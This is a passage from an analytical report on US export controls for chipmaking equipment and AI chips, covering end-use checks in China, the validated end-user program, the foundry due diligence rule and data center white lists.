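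With a certificate, the Chinese ministry knows about the sale and has vouched for the buyer before any American asks to visit, so it is hard for the ministry to claim it didn't know. But the exporter has to wait for the ministry's review. By November 2011 the delays were troublesome enough that the two governments agreed to shorten that review, according to *China High Technology Trade*, an American government web page.

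### No resistance and no diversion

According to USINFO (2004), the State Department's information service, Juster told a congressional subcommittee in May 2004 that the agreement allowed more than 20 high-priority inspections and that some had begun. Verification would make a number of Chinese companies eligible for more licensed exports. That October, he said that American teams were making their visits on schedule without "any resistance" and had so far found no diversion. USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004) contrasted this with years when China had frustrated such visits.

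The report of no resistance was informative, but the absence of diversion was weaker evidence. If one Chinese buyer in seven had been diverting goods, officers who visited 20 buyers chosen at random would still have had about a one-in-20 chance of finding nothing wrong. The actual visits were not random, and the companies had advance notice. An officer could also confirm that a company still had the goods but miss a diversion because the company was using them for something the license forbade.

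Juster offered countries a reward for access, saying that BIS could be more flexible about licenses for those that granted it but not for those that denied it or made it too difficult. China wanted American technology and American companies wanted to sell it, so both governments had a reason to keep the visits going.

Problems remained after the good start. In March 2006, Commerce's auditors reported that the end-use check programs in China and Hong Kong needed improvement, although they discussed the checks in China in a classified appendix. The following month, the two commerce ministries reviewed the arrangement and still described its "full implementation" as essential to trade in civilian high technology (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006), so the work was probably unfinished.

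### Turning delay into a penalty

By 2022 the visits had stopped. Kevin Kurland, a senior BIS enforcement official, said China had not allowed a check in more than two years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The ministries could still consult under the 2004 letters, but consultation did not let BIS make its counterpart set a date for a check.

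The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did have the Unverified List, and exporters can't use license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain goods without a license, for a listed party. But the list was designed to be reversible. In fiscal 2004, BIS removed six companies after completing the checks it had asked for and added five that its officers had been unable to check. A company whose government never allowed a visit could also stay on the list indefinitely without necessarily facing anything worse.

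The October 2022 policy added the two 60-day deadlines. Suppose BIS asks on March 1 to visit a company in Shanghai and the Chinese government does not arrange the visit. BIS would start the process of adding the company to the Unverified List on April 30 and would start moving it to the Entity List on June 29 at the earliest. In practice it would take longer, because officials need time to prepare each listing.

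These deadlines also made it harder for China to wait out the 180-day limit. Previously, a ministry could keep postponing a visit until the inspection period expired, without consequences for the company. Now the company could lose its American suppliers even after BIS no longer had the right to inspect that shipment.

In 2006, BIS officers rated a company's refusal to meet them as unfavorable, the same rating they gave for a broken license condition. By late 2020, BIS guidance treated "unverified" as a separate rating, which was not an accusation of diversion. Under the 2022 policy, a company could still be put on the Entity List because a check never took place.

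### Whether the pressure worked

China soon began scheduling visits. At a Senate hearing in the spring of 2023, Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, said the bureau had completed more than 90 checks in China in seven months. He credited the new policy, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). Kurland later put the first-year total at more than 130. BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List in December 2022 and another 27 in August 2023, about a week before Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo traveled to Beijing.

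Figures from the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General show a similar shift. The auditors counted 84 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong combined in each of fiscal 2020 and 2021. The count rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, which began six days before BIS announced the policy. These totals probably understate the change on the mainland, because if China was allowing no visits in fiscal 2021, that year's 84 verifications must have taken place in Hong Kong or ended without a visit.

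The timing doesn't prove the policy was responsible. China had largely closed its borders during the pandemic and dropped most of its restrictions in December 2022, so some visits would probably have resumed anyway. But by mid-December BIS had already finished enough checks to take the first group of companies off the list, so the cooperation began before travel became easy. Relations between the two governments were also improving that autumn, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the threat from that of the diplomacy.

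BIS applied the same deadlines to Russia, but got no cooperation and moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. The United States had already cut off most high-technology trade with Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine, so Russian companies had little left to lose. Chinese companies still bought a great deal from American suppliers and could press their government to let the officers in. The threat of the Entity List seems to work on a country that values the trade, so it should become weaker as the United States bans more of that trade.

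The surge is also weak evidence of the quality of the visits. If only one full-time officer could work in China, 130 checks a year meant more than one every two working days, unless colleagues from elsewhere helped. The count fell to 174 in fiscal 2024, still about twice the level before the policy. BIS also did not always use what it learned, a failure that more cooperation from Beijing would not have corrected. The auditors found 13 verifications, among those BIS staff had left open, after which BIS had failed to put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on its Watch List. In five cases it had not opened the preliminary investigation that its own guidance required.

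The pressure did not change the terms of access either. In its December 2023 report, published after the surge, the House committee still called on the Commerce Department to renegotiate the agreement or restrict exports to China further, arguing that BIS could not make meaningful checks there. Michael McCaul, the committee's chairman, accused BIS of allowing a virtually unrestricted flow of American technology to companies under Communist Party control, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023). McCaul was a long-standing critic of BIS, and the report was not binding. But its complaint about the 180-day limit does not depend on his wider accusation. The number of completed visits can rise even if they all take place too early to detect a later transfer.

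### Promises from other governments

The United States has also relaxed export restrictions based on a foreign government's own controls. In 2004, India took steps to prevent the spread of sensitive technology and to ensure that its companies complied with American export rules. In return, the United States removed the headquarters of India's space agency from the Entity List and adopted a presumption of approval for many other exports to the agency. Three years later, *U.S. Dual-Use Exports Controls for India Should Continue to Be Closely Monitored*, a report by Commerce's auditors, questioned whether India had carried out all its commitments and listed the arrangement for end-use checks among its concerns.

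Hong Kong received easier terms on a similar basis. A 1992 US law supported its access to sensitive technology as long as Hong Kong protected that technology, and for years exporters could send many goods there without the license required for the mainland. American export rules now treat Hong Kong as part of China. A government can withdraw favorable terms when it no longer trusts the assurance behind them, but this does not recover goods already delivered.

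Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, today's main cases, have been a concern since at least 2004. That year, BIS counted both among the shipping hubs it was working with to stop illegal trade, and it had an officer in Abu Dhabi. The stakes rose when both countries became sites for large AI data centers.

In May 2025, when the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. That November, the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, but the department gave little detail about them.

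Assurances of this kind are unusually strong in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and the Emirates' national security adviser chairs G42, so each government can make its company obey. For the same reason, neither government is an independent check on the buyer. If either government decided to let a Chinese partner use the chips, its assurance would be worthless, and BIS would need its own access to the site and records to find out.

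Since July 14, 2025, Malaysia has required anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips from the country, or moves them through it, to have a permit. Companies must give at least 30 days' notice. At the imagined data center, an operator who sent servers on to China without a permit would now break Malaysian law as well as American law. Malaysian customs officers and police also have powers there that an American visitor lacks.

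However, the permit rule applies only when chips leave Malaysia, so it does little about an operator who keeps all 100 servers there and rents them to a forbidden customer. A smuggler who mislabels a crate will not apply for a permit, so the rule's value depends on how often Malaysian officials open crates and compare their contents with the paperwork.

### The 2026 proposals

Early in 2026 the Commerce Department considered making such arrangements a general condition of large chip sales. According to press reports that March, its draft rule divided orders by size. Orders for up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have gone through a fairly simple review. Buyers of more than that would have needed clearance before applying for a license and might have had to accept site visits by American officials. If one company wanted more than 200,000 chips in a single country, the host government would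 have had to give security assurances and invest in American AI.

The scale makes sense if the main danger is a foreign state amassing a huge stock of computing power. A government can make promises about a single giant campus that it could not sensibly make about every small server room. But under these thresholds, the 35,000 chips authorized for each Gulf company would have required site visits at most. The 800 chips at the imagined data center in Malaysia would have received the lightest treatment, even though small orders suit a smuggler who uses several front companies.

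The department withdrew the draft from interagency review later that month, so it never took effect in that form. Under the licensing rule of November 2026, BIS can still make a site visit or a government's promise a condition of a particular license. Exporters then have to negotiate conditions for each sale, and governments cannot know in advance what they will have to agree to for a given number of chips.

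### How long a seller may keep watching

China has most consistently resisted inspections long after delivery. In 1998 it ruled out any check of a computer more than six months after arrival, and a quarter of a century later the limit was still 180 days. In effect, China has let Americans inspect newly delivered goods but refused to allow monitoring throughout the goods' life.

The objection has some force. A Chinese company that has paid for a server owns it, and a right to return every year to inspect it would give a foreign government a lasting say over property on Chinese soil. The inspectors are also hardly neutral, and few governments would welcome such visitors from a rival. American export control officers are enforcement agents who hold diplomatic rank as commercial officers, and what they see in a data center could be useful to American intelligence.

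American officials have replied mainly by linking trade to inspections. Juster in effect said that China was free to refuse checks but could not then expect generous licensing. In its 2006 proposal, BIS offered Chinese civilian companies with good records easier access to American goods if they accepted on-site reviews. The House committee took a harder line in 2023, calling for fewer exports if China would not change the terms. It also pointed out that BIS had up to five years to check goods in other countries, which undercuts any complaint that American inspectors were singling China out.

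These replies explain why a seller may set conditions, but they do not remove the objection to foreign officials on Chinese territory. A practical problem also remains, because the license conditions on a chip continue after delivery while the right to inspect it in China expires. A buyer who meant to move the chips elsewhere could keep them in place and allow every inspection for six months, then move them once the right had expired.

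## White lists in chip manufacturing

In the mid-2000s, American companies needed a license for most exports of chipmaking equipment and materials to China. In 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began allowing buyers there that passed a review in advance to receive certain controlled goods without a license for each shipment. In return, a buyer had to keep records and agree to admit American officials for as long as it stayed on the list. BIS calls such a buyer a validated end user (VEU).

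Chip factories had a lot to gain from white lists. In 2008, making a chip took about two months and more than 250 steps, on equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Such a factory constantly orders machines, parts and chemicals, and one late license can hold up production.

In January 2025 BIS also began using white lists to approve certain companies that design or package chips, because it feared that factories outside China were unknowingly making advanced chips for banned Chinese customers.

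### How a buyer becomes a validated end user

An ordinary license belongs to the exporter, covers its sales to one buyer and generally lasts two years. VEU status belongs to the buyer and has no expiry date, and any exporter can use it to ship the approved goods. The buyer also becomes responsible for following the conditions.

To apply, a company sends BIS a list of the goods it wants and the sites where it will use them, and promises to accept visits. According to a September 2008 GAO study, Commerce officials then checked the applicant's ownership, its record with earlier licenses and its plan for following the rules. They also compared its account with enforcement files and considered whether the goods suited its business. Intelligence agencies looked into everyone involved.

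The application next went to the End-User Review Committee, where Commerce sits with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The committee looked for companies that did only civilian business, had followed American export rules and could produce reliable records. It also considered their ties to other firms. It could ask for a visit before deciding, but there were none for the first five companies because members already knew them from their many license applications. Admission required a unanimous vote, so any one agency could block it. Removal required only a majority.

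Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) application rules as of May 2026, buyers in China and India can apply for this status. Data centers have a separate version. A Chinese site may use the goods only for civil purposes, while an Indian site may also use them for military purposes. The program does not cover goods that BIS controls for missile technology or crime control reasons. The buyer must use the goods at its own site or one it effectively controls, and it needs permission to pass them on.

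BIS can add conditions in its approval letter, such as a limit on the kinds of chips a plant may make or a requirement to screen customers. It treats these letters as confidential, so outsiders can't tell what a listed company has promised.

Most of the monitoring is done through paperwork. Before the first shipment, the exporter must obtain a written certification from the buyer about how it will use the goods. The exporter must also tell the buyer which goods it is shipping under the program, so that neither can later claim ignorance. Companies that re-export goods to a listed buyer from a third country report the quantities and values to BIS every year. BIS reviews the records periodically and can ask to see them on site. A listed company must also report any important change to the information in its application.

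In 2008 Commerce planned to review each company every six months, using its reports, public information and intelligence. After a company's first shipment under the program, officials would also compare these with American customs data. The committee could then decide whether a visit was necessary.

This arrangement suits a chip factory better than it would a data center. A large chipmaking machine is hard to move and needs regular service from its manufacturer, so it is unlikely to be diverted unnoticed. It is harder to check what the factory makes with it, because the same machine can produce chips for washing machines or for radar. The committee therefore valued companies that tracked their orders well enough for officials to check who their customers were. Even older equipment needed monitoring, because weapons are generally designed around older chips.

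### What auditors found in 2008

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had asked GAO how far China's chipmaking had advanced since 2002, how American export policy had changed, and what benefits and drawbacks the changes had brought. The auditors studied license data and interviewed officials in both countries. They also visited the three companies that could receive chipmaking equipment or materials under the program: Applied Materials China, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) and Hua Hong NEC. At the time, China's most advanced chipmaker was about one generation behind American ones.

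Commerce expected the program to help both trade and security. The first five companies had accounted for 18 percent of the value of licensed trade with China in 2006, and Commerce thought that five more would bring the share to 40 percent. With fewer licenses to review for familiar buyers, its staff could examine unfamiliar ones more closely. But a senior Commerce official told the auditors that the number of applications was rising every year, so the time saved might only keep scrutiny at its existing level.

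Exporters hardly used the program at first. By June 2008, only one of the three companies had received anything through it. About 6 percent of American exports of chipmaking equipment to China since October 2007 had gone to validated end users under the program, and the rest had gone under licenses. In three cases, Commerce issued licenses for goods that could have been shipped without them.

One company told the auditors that it was still upgrading its administrative systems and planned to switch that autumn, and another blamed a slowdown in the industry. Both problems were temporary, and nine months was a short time to judge a new program. More seriously, companies said some suppliers kept using licenses because Commerce had begun asking for extra paperwork from the Chinese government, which removed much of the program's advantage.

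Commerce wanted the paperwork because it was having trouble arranging visits. In October 2007, the same month that BIS approved the first five companies, China's commerce ministry forbade companies in China to host foreign officials for export-control investigations without its permission. The listed companies had promised to allow visits but could not do so without the ministry's consent. The ministry also asked the United States not to approve any more companies until the two governments had agreed on terms for visits.

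The ministry was willing to allow visits under the 2004 understanding or under a new agreement written for the program. The 2004 understanding required an end-user certificate from the ministry. Exporters already needed one for ordinary licensed shipments worth more than $50,000. BIS had not required certificates when it set up the program, so in April 2008 it asked the five companies to obtain them voluntarily. It then requested one visit, but the two governments postponed it while they negotiated.

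BIS was not well prepared for the visits either. In March 2008 its export control officer in Beijing told the auditors she knew of no procedures for them. The following month, Commerce circulated draft procedures for choosing which companies to visit, but the other agencies had not agreed to them by September. Commerce had no procedures for the visits themselves.

GAO recommended suspending the program in China until Commerce had both an agreement and procedures. Commerce refused, saying the study rested on a false premise. It argued that the 2004 understanding covered every export-control inspection in China and that officers could use the ordinary procedures for end-use checks, with guidance tailored to each company. Commerce admitted that the certificates were "cumbersome" in a program meant to ease trade. It said it was therefore negotiating an addendum to the understanding, and that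 the addendum was nearly complete.

The auditors changed their report to acknowledge that Commerce could use the 2004 understanding as a stopgap, but they kept their recommendation. They pointed out that an ordinary check determines whether a company is using a particular item as the license states. A review of a validated end user has to cover much more, and Commerce itself had repeatedly described the two as separate activities.

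Commerce was right that it had some means of access, and China's ministry agreed. But companies could decline to seek the certificates this access depended on, and the ministry could withhold its consent. A promise of visits was one of the main reasons for trusting a company with unlicensed goods, so Commerce should have settled the terms of those visits before approving any company.

Ordinary licensing was not clearly safer, though. Between fiscal 2002 and 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licenses for chipmaking equipment and materials for China, and 903 of them required it to check the goods after delivery. Commerce would not let the auditors publish how many of those checks it had made.

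Commerce also objected to the terms "trusted" and "Chinese companies". It said it relied on screening, though its officials had used the word "trusted" in public, including before Congress. Of the five companies, two were subsidiaries of American firms, two were joint ventures with partial Chinese ownership, and one was a public company traded in New York and Hong Kong.

In December 2020 BIS put that last company, SMIC, on the Entity List because of concern about its links to the Chinese military. SMIC had been receiving American equipment without a license, and now it needed one for anything subject to American export rules. A company's license history in 2007 could not show what it, or the US government, would do later. But the case does not prove that the original screening was wrong, since 13 years had passed and American policy had become much stricter.

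### Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel lose their status

By the 2020s, the most important factories on the list were foreign-owned. Samsung made memory chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix made them in Wuxi. SK Hynix had also bought Intel's factory in Dalian, which was still on the list under Intel's name. VEU status became much more valuable after the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, because it let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their factories while Chinese competitors lost access to many of the same tools. BIS could also exempt a listed factory from its restrictions on advanced chipmaking in China and on Americans who support that chipmaking.

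BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), published on September 2, removed all three factories from the list. The change took effect on December 31, which gave the owners 120 days to apply for licenses.

BIS called the old arrangement a loophole and said it gave a few foreign companies a privilege that no American-owned chip factory in China had. It intended to license what the factories needed to continue their existing operations, but not to let them expand or upgrade their technology. At the end of December the US government gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual licenses to bring equipment into their Chinese factories in 2026.

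The fairness argument is reasonable but has little to do with security, since BIS could have resolved the unfairness by offering the same status to American-owned factories. The worry about upgrades is stronger. A factory in China trains local engineers and could one day come under Chinese control, whoever owns it now. If the United States wants to limit how advanced chipmaking in China becomes, it has reason to control what goes into foreign-owned factories too.

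BIS could have pursued that aim without abolishing the status. It can revise an authorization in part, and its approval letters can limit the chips that a factory makes. The main advantage of an annual license is that it expires. Officials have to act to tighten a validated end user's terms, and they need a majority of the committee to remove the company. With an annual license, the company has to reapply and officials can change the terms each time, which gives the US government more control and more opportunities to bargain over issues unrelated to the factory.

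The main drawback for owners is uncertainty. Two listed companies told GAO in 2008 that the status made long-term planning easier because they no longer had to wonder whether they would get a license. An owner may have to choose new equipment several years ahead, but an annual license covers only one of those years. The owner also has to anticipate which parts the factory will need, and a machine that breaks down unexpectedly can stand idle while officials consider a request. American equipment makers also lose sales if their customers turn to suppliers in other countries.

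The costs should remain modest as long as BIS keeps approving ordinary operations. If it refuses upgrades for many years, however, the factories will become less competitive, and the owners may close or sell them. A sale to a Chinese company would leave the United States with less influence over the equipment.

The revocation also gives other companies less reason to accept the burdens of a white list, because the status may not last. A company that keeps good records and admits inspectors might reasonably expect to keep its status, but the owners of these three factories lost theirs because American policy toward China had changed. BIS did not justify the revocation by accusing the factories of diverting anything.

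### The Sophgo case

Controls on equipment do not stop a Chinese company from having its chips made abroad. Many chip companies own no factories and send their designs to a contract chipmaker, or foundry. The largest foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. Because foundries use American technology, US export rules apply to many of the chips they make, even if the chips never pass through the United States.

In October 2024 researchers at TechInsights found that TSMC had made a key part of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors. Huawei had been under a strict American ban since 2020, so TSMC should not have been making it. According to a letter that John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), sent to BIS that August, Sophgo, a Chinese design company, had ordered the parts as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei.

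The letter values these orders at about $500 million and says that Huawei obtained millions of dies, the small pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits. Both figures are estimates that rely on the research firm SemiAnalysis. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei. When Moolenaar wrote the letter, TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion and had cut ties with other customers over similar concerns.

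An end-use check would have helped little here. The buyer was a real company, and the dies were meant to be built into a finished product. Examining that product revealed the diversion, but by then Huawei already had the parts. The diversion had to be stopped before the dies left Taiwan, and TSMC was best placed to stop it. But TSMC relied on what its customer said about the chip and who would use it.

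### Presuming that a chip is controlled

BIS responded with the foundry due diligence rule. It took effect on January 16, 2025, and companies had to comply with its new requirements from January 31 (Federal Register, 2025). Previously, a chip needed a license only if its specifications crossed the control thresholds, so a customer could avoid the requirement by giving the foundry false specifications. Under the new rule, a foundry must initially assume that an advanced chip is controlled.

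The assumption covers logic chips, which process data, if a foundry makes them with 16- or 14-nanometer or more advanced technology, or with transistors that are not flat. (The "nanometer" figure labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and lower numbers are newer.) The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that the foundry must presume such a chip meets the threshold for advanced AI chips and is meant for data centers. The assumption therefore covers a huge number of harmless products, including the main processors of most recent phones.

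BIS therefore gave companies three ways to overcome the presumption. In one, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, a foundry can rely on an "approved" or "authorized" designer who attests that the chip is below the performance threshold. BIS publishes a list of approved designers. An authorized designer does not need to be on the list but must give the foundry certain information, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

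The other two ways depend on the chip's transistor count. The foundry can package the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and confirm that the finished chip is within the limit. Or a packaging company on another BIS list can do the same. The limit is normally 30 billion transistors, and Nvidia's H200 has about 80 billion.

Packaging matters because a packaging company may combine several of a foundry's dies in one chip. A die that looks too small to be a concern can become half of a powerful AI processor. If the foundry ships bare dies to the customer, it can't be sure what chips they will end up in, but someone who sees the finished package can count everything inside it.

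A transistor count is a crude measure of computing power, because many transistors store data or do other jobs. But it is harder to lie about than performance. A foundry knows roughly how many transistors fit in a square millimeter of silicon, so it can check a customer's figure against the size of the die without knowing who will eventually use the chip.

A small German company might design a controller for factory robots and have TSMC make it with 7-nanometer technology. The company has no reason to be on a BIS list. TSMC must presume that the controller is an AI chip, but it can package the chip in Taiwan, confirm that it has 5 billion transistors, and ship it without a license.

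Sophgo would have found the system much harder to use. BIS does not admit companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies to either list, so Sophgo could not have become an approved designer. To rely on a transistor count, it would have had to let TSMC or an approved company package the chips outside China, so it could not have received the bare dies and passed them to Huawei.

이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, that the companies relying on the transistor count were mainly smaller designers without approved status. BIS had approved 24 packaging companies worldwide, six of them South Korean, including Samsung Electronics.

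### A doubt about whether the rule still applied

The foundry rule told foundries which chips to treat as controlled, but the worldwide license requirement for those chips came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had issued a day earlier. After BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, a foundry could argue that it needed no license to send a die to an unapproved designer outside China, even if it had to presume the die was controlled.

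In his letter, Moolenaar asked BIS to remove this doubt, either with guidance or with a new rule that formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and restored a separate requirement for foundries. He had no evidence that foundries were exploiting the gap. To the committee's knowledge, TSMC and others had kept following the foundry rule, and many companies already read the law as he did. He worried that a foundry might adopt the other reading later, or use it as a defense if BIS accused it of a violation.

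The House Select Committee on China presented the approved companies as a safeguard for trade with friendly countries. Its web page about the letter, *Moolenaar* (2026), called them an "allied whitelist" of vetted customers who could buy without a license. This slightly overstates their freedom to buy, since an approved designer still has to attest that its chip is below the threshold.

### Fewer ways out after November 2026

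The rule that rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026 also narrowed the foundry rule's exceptions. Morrison Foerster notes that, for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized, a transistor count no longer overcomes the presumption if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Russia or certain other countries of concern. The same applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS has singled out for their diversion risk.

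| Designer | Ways to avoid a license before the change | Ways to avoid a license since the change |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorized | Designer's attestation, or a transistor count | The same as before |
| Unlisted German company with a German parent | Transistor count | Transistor count |
| Unlisted Singaporean company with a Singaporean parent | Transistor count | None, unless it becomes approved or authorized |
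| Singaporean company with a Chinese parent | Transistor count | None, because BIS will not put it on the approved list |

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the change gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. In the suspected scheme, a Chinese investor sets up a company in Southeast Asia, which divides an AI processor into chips that each stay below the limit. The company then has the chips made in South Korea or Taiwan. Every transistor count would be accurate, but the buyer could still connect the chips to build a powerful computer.

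The new rules had a quick effect. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported on November 20 that TSMC would halt some Chinese orders for chips at 16 nanometers and below unless the customers obtained American licenses. Most Chinese designers would have to use considerably older 28- and 40-nanometer technology. TSMC said only that it knew of the rules and would comply where they applied.

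The change makes diversion harder, but it also replaces a physical test of the chip with a judgment about its designer. A phone-chip designer in Singapore can no longer qualify by having someone count its chip's transistors, even if the chip is far too weak for AI. It has to persuade BIS that it is what it claims to be, or find another way to qualify. South Korean foundries and packaging companies worry about losing such customers. A skilled smuggler will look for ways around the new requirement, by hiding a Chinese owner or by setting up the design company in a country that BIS has not named, where a transistor count is still enough.

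### Different kinds of trust

BIS trusts a validated end user to keep behaving as it did before, so it relies on the company's history, records and willingness to accept visits. With an approved chip designer, BIS depends mainly on the company telling the truth about each new chip. A packaging company did not design the chip and may have little interest in who buys it, so its statements about the chip are more credible than the designer's, although it still earns money from the customer whose chip it is checking.

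The same interagency committee decides who is admitted in both cases, and it weighs much the same evidence. A refusal doesn't create any new license requirement or prevent the company from applying for ordinary licenses. After admission, different organizations do the checking. BIS itself reviews the records of validated end users, and it has difficulty gaining access in China. Under the foundry rule, a private company checks each chip before delivery, usually in a country friendly to the United States. No government inspector could do this for every order, and the potential penalty against TSMC gives the company a reason to be careful.

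BIS can suspend or revoke any of these approvals, wholly or in part, but it often depends on the company to report changes. An approved designer must report when a new owner takes control of it, and the committee then reconsiders its status using the original criteria. The designer must ask to be removed if it can no longer follow the rules. A company secretly acquired by a Chinese buyer is unlikely to do either, so foundries also have to investigate who owns their customers.

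Losing approval can hurt a chip designer sooner than a factory. A factory that loses VEU status keeps its machines and can go on making chips while its parts and materials last. A designer with no factory of its own needs a foundry for every batch, and its next order will need a license if it cannot use a transistor count to show that its chips are harmless.

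## White lists for data centers and checks on their remote customers

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its validated end-user (VEU) program to data centers in October 2024, it asked operators about their customers as well as their machines. It did so because data centers sell computing time over a network, often to customers in other countries, while a chip factory makes products that an inspector can count before they reach the customer.

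### What an operator had to disclose

BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) offered the new status to data centers in countries where the most advanced chips needed a license, except countries under a US arms embargo. This excluded China, even though chip factories there could join the original program. An approved operator could receive chips, and most other controlled goods a data center needs, without a license for each shipment.

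An applicant had to list its current and potential customers unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented it from doing so. It also had to describe its dealings with anyone on the Entity List or on several US sanctions lists. BIS asked who could enter the building, who could log in to the machines and which companies supplied the network. A cloud provider had to explain how it identified its tenants and controlled their accounts.

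The application also had to include a plan showing how much computing power each end use would require, which BIS could later compare with actual use. For example, if a tenant said it needed 50 chips to analyze hospital scans and then ran 700 continuously, officials would have reason to question it.

After approval, the operator had to report to BIS every six months on its inventory, when each delivery arrived and who received it, how the operator was using its computing power, and what each current customer was doing with its share. In principle, these reports cover all four questions about a conditional sale. The general rules for chip factories did not require the factory itself to file regular reports of this kind.

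Operators wrote these reports themselves, so the reports' value depended on what BIS could check. Operators had to agree to on-site reviews by American officials, who would look for misuse of computing power as well as missing chips. Officials could also ask for the records behind the reports, but operators kept those records and could leave things out of them.

BIS also wanted assurances from the host government that the technology would be safe there. That government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments itself, so a careful operator could fail to qualify if the government was unwilling to cooperate. The reviewing committee also considered the country's own export controls. BIS expected the rule to produce only about ten applications.

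### Universal and national status

In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, made this status part of a worldwide licensing system. The rule favored companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. It left the strict policy toward China and other arms-embargoed countries unchanged. For all other countries, it limited how much computing power could go to a buyer or country.

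The rule split the data center status in two. Companies with headquarters and parents in the favored group could apply for *universal* status, which let them build data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries under one authorization. Other companies with no parent from China or another embargoed country could apply for *national* status, which covered one country at a time. The table shows the main limits, and its last column converts them into H200s at 15,832 TPP each.

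| Route | Limit on total processing performance (TPP) | Equivalent in H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license | 26.9 million a year for each buyer | About 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million for each country, 2025 to 2027 | About 49,900 |
| National status, early 2025 | 633 million for each company in each country | About 40,000 |
| National status, 2027 | 5,064 million for each company in each country | About 320,000 |
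| Universal status | A share of the company's total computing power | No fixed number |

A country's allocation for ordinary licenses could double if its government gave suitable assurances. BIS set the limits for national status at about the size of cluster needed to train the best models a year earlier, so foreign companies could build large data centers but would stay roughly one generation behind.

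A company with universal status could place no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the favored group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. A company that owned a million H200s could put up to 70,000 in Malaysia. One that owned 10,000 could put only 700 there, too few to fill the 100 servers in the earlier example. The percentages favored the largest cloud companies. Any company could raise the number of chips it was allowed abroad by buying more for use at home.

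These limits were meant to keep the largest clusters in countries that BIS considered safe, but they did little to identify the people using the machines. The accompanying security guidelines were meant to do that. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required an operator to be free of ties to foreign military and intelligence end users, vet its staff, and report chip losses and resales. The operator's server rooms could not have windows, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify its security every year.

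The guidelines forbade operators to train the most advanced closed models for customers headquartered outside the favored group. But even this demanding white list allowed those customers to rent computing power for inference, which means running a trained model, and to make limited changes to existing advanced models.

### What remains of the status

Companies were supposed to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025. That month BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements, but it left them in the regulations. The data center guidelines were still there in August 2026. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule (Morrison Foerster). The new rule's Federal Register citation appears in the title of an investor newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

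It is unclear how much of the data center status survived. BIS created it before the Diffusion Rule, so repealing that rule does not necessarily abolish it. But the Diffusion Rule replaced the original status with the universal and national versions. If BIS removed those without restoring the 2024 text, operators may have no status to apply for. Either way, some of the guidelines no longer serve a purpose, because the November rule abolished the control on AI models that they refer to.

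It is also uncertain whether any operator ever obtained the status. Operators in Malaysia had little reason to seek it between May 2025 and November 2026, because BIS was not enforcing a license requirement for ordinary sales there. The Commerce Department announced its approvals for the Gulf companies G42 and Humain as permission to buy a set number of chips, which resembles a license more than a place on a white list. The status would be much more useful to Malaysian operators now that their purchases need licenses again.

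### Megaspeed and the problem of remote use

A trusted data center can still serve untrusted customers, and until November 2026 American export rules largely allowed this. In 2009, BIS advised that supplying computing power over a network fell outside its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country.

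Megaspeed became the best-known company in this debate. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), citing The Hill, describes it as a Singapore-based data center business that buys from Nvidia. The report of $12 billion in chip deals mentioned earlier called it a Chinese company. Both descriptions could be accurate if Megaspeed has a Chinese parent, but they could also reflect a disagreement about who controls it.

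Press reports have connected the company to chip sales to China, but such reports are allegations and not findings by a court or regulator. They could also describe very different conduct:

- If someone moved the chips from Southeast Asia to China without a license, this was diversion.
- If the chips stayed outside China but Megaspeed had a Chinese ultimate parent, the sales needed licenses because of who owned the buyer.
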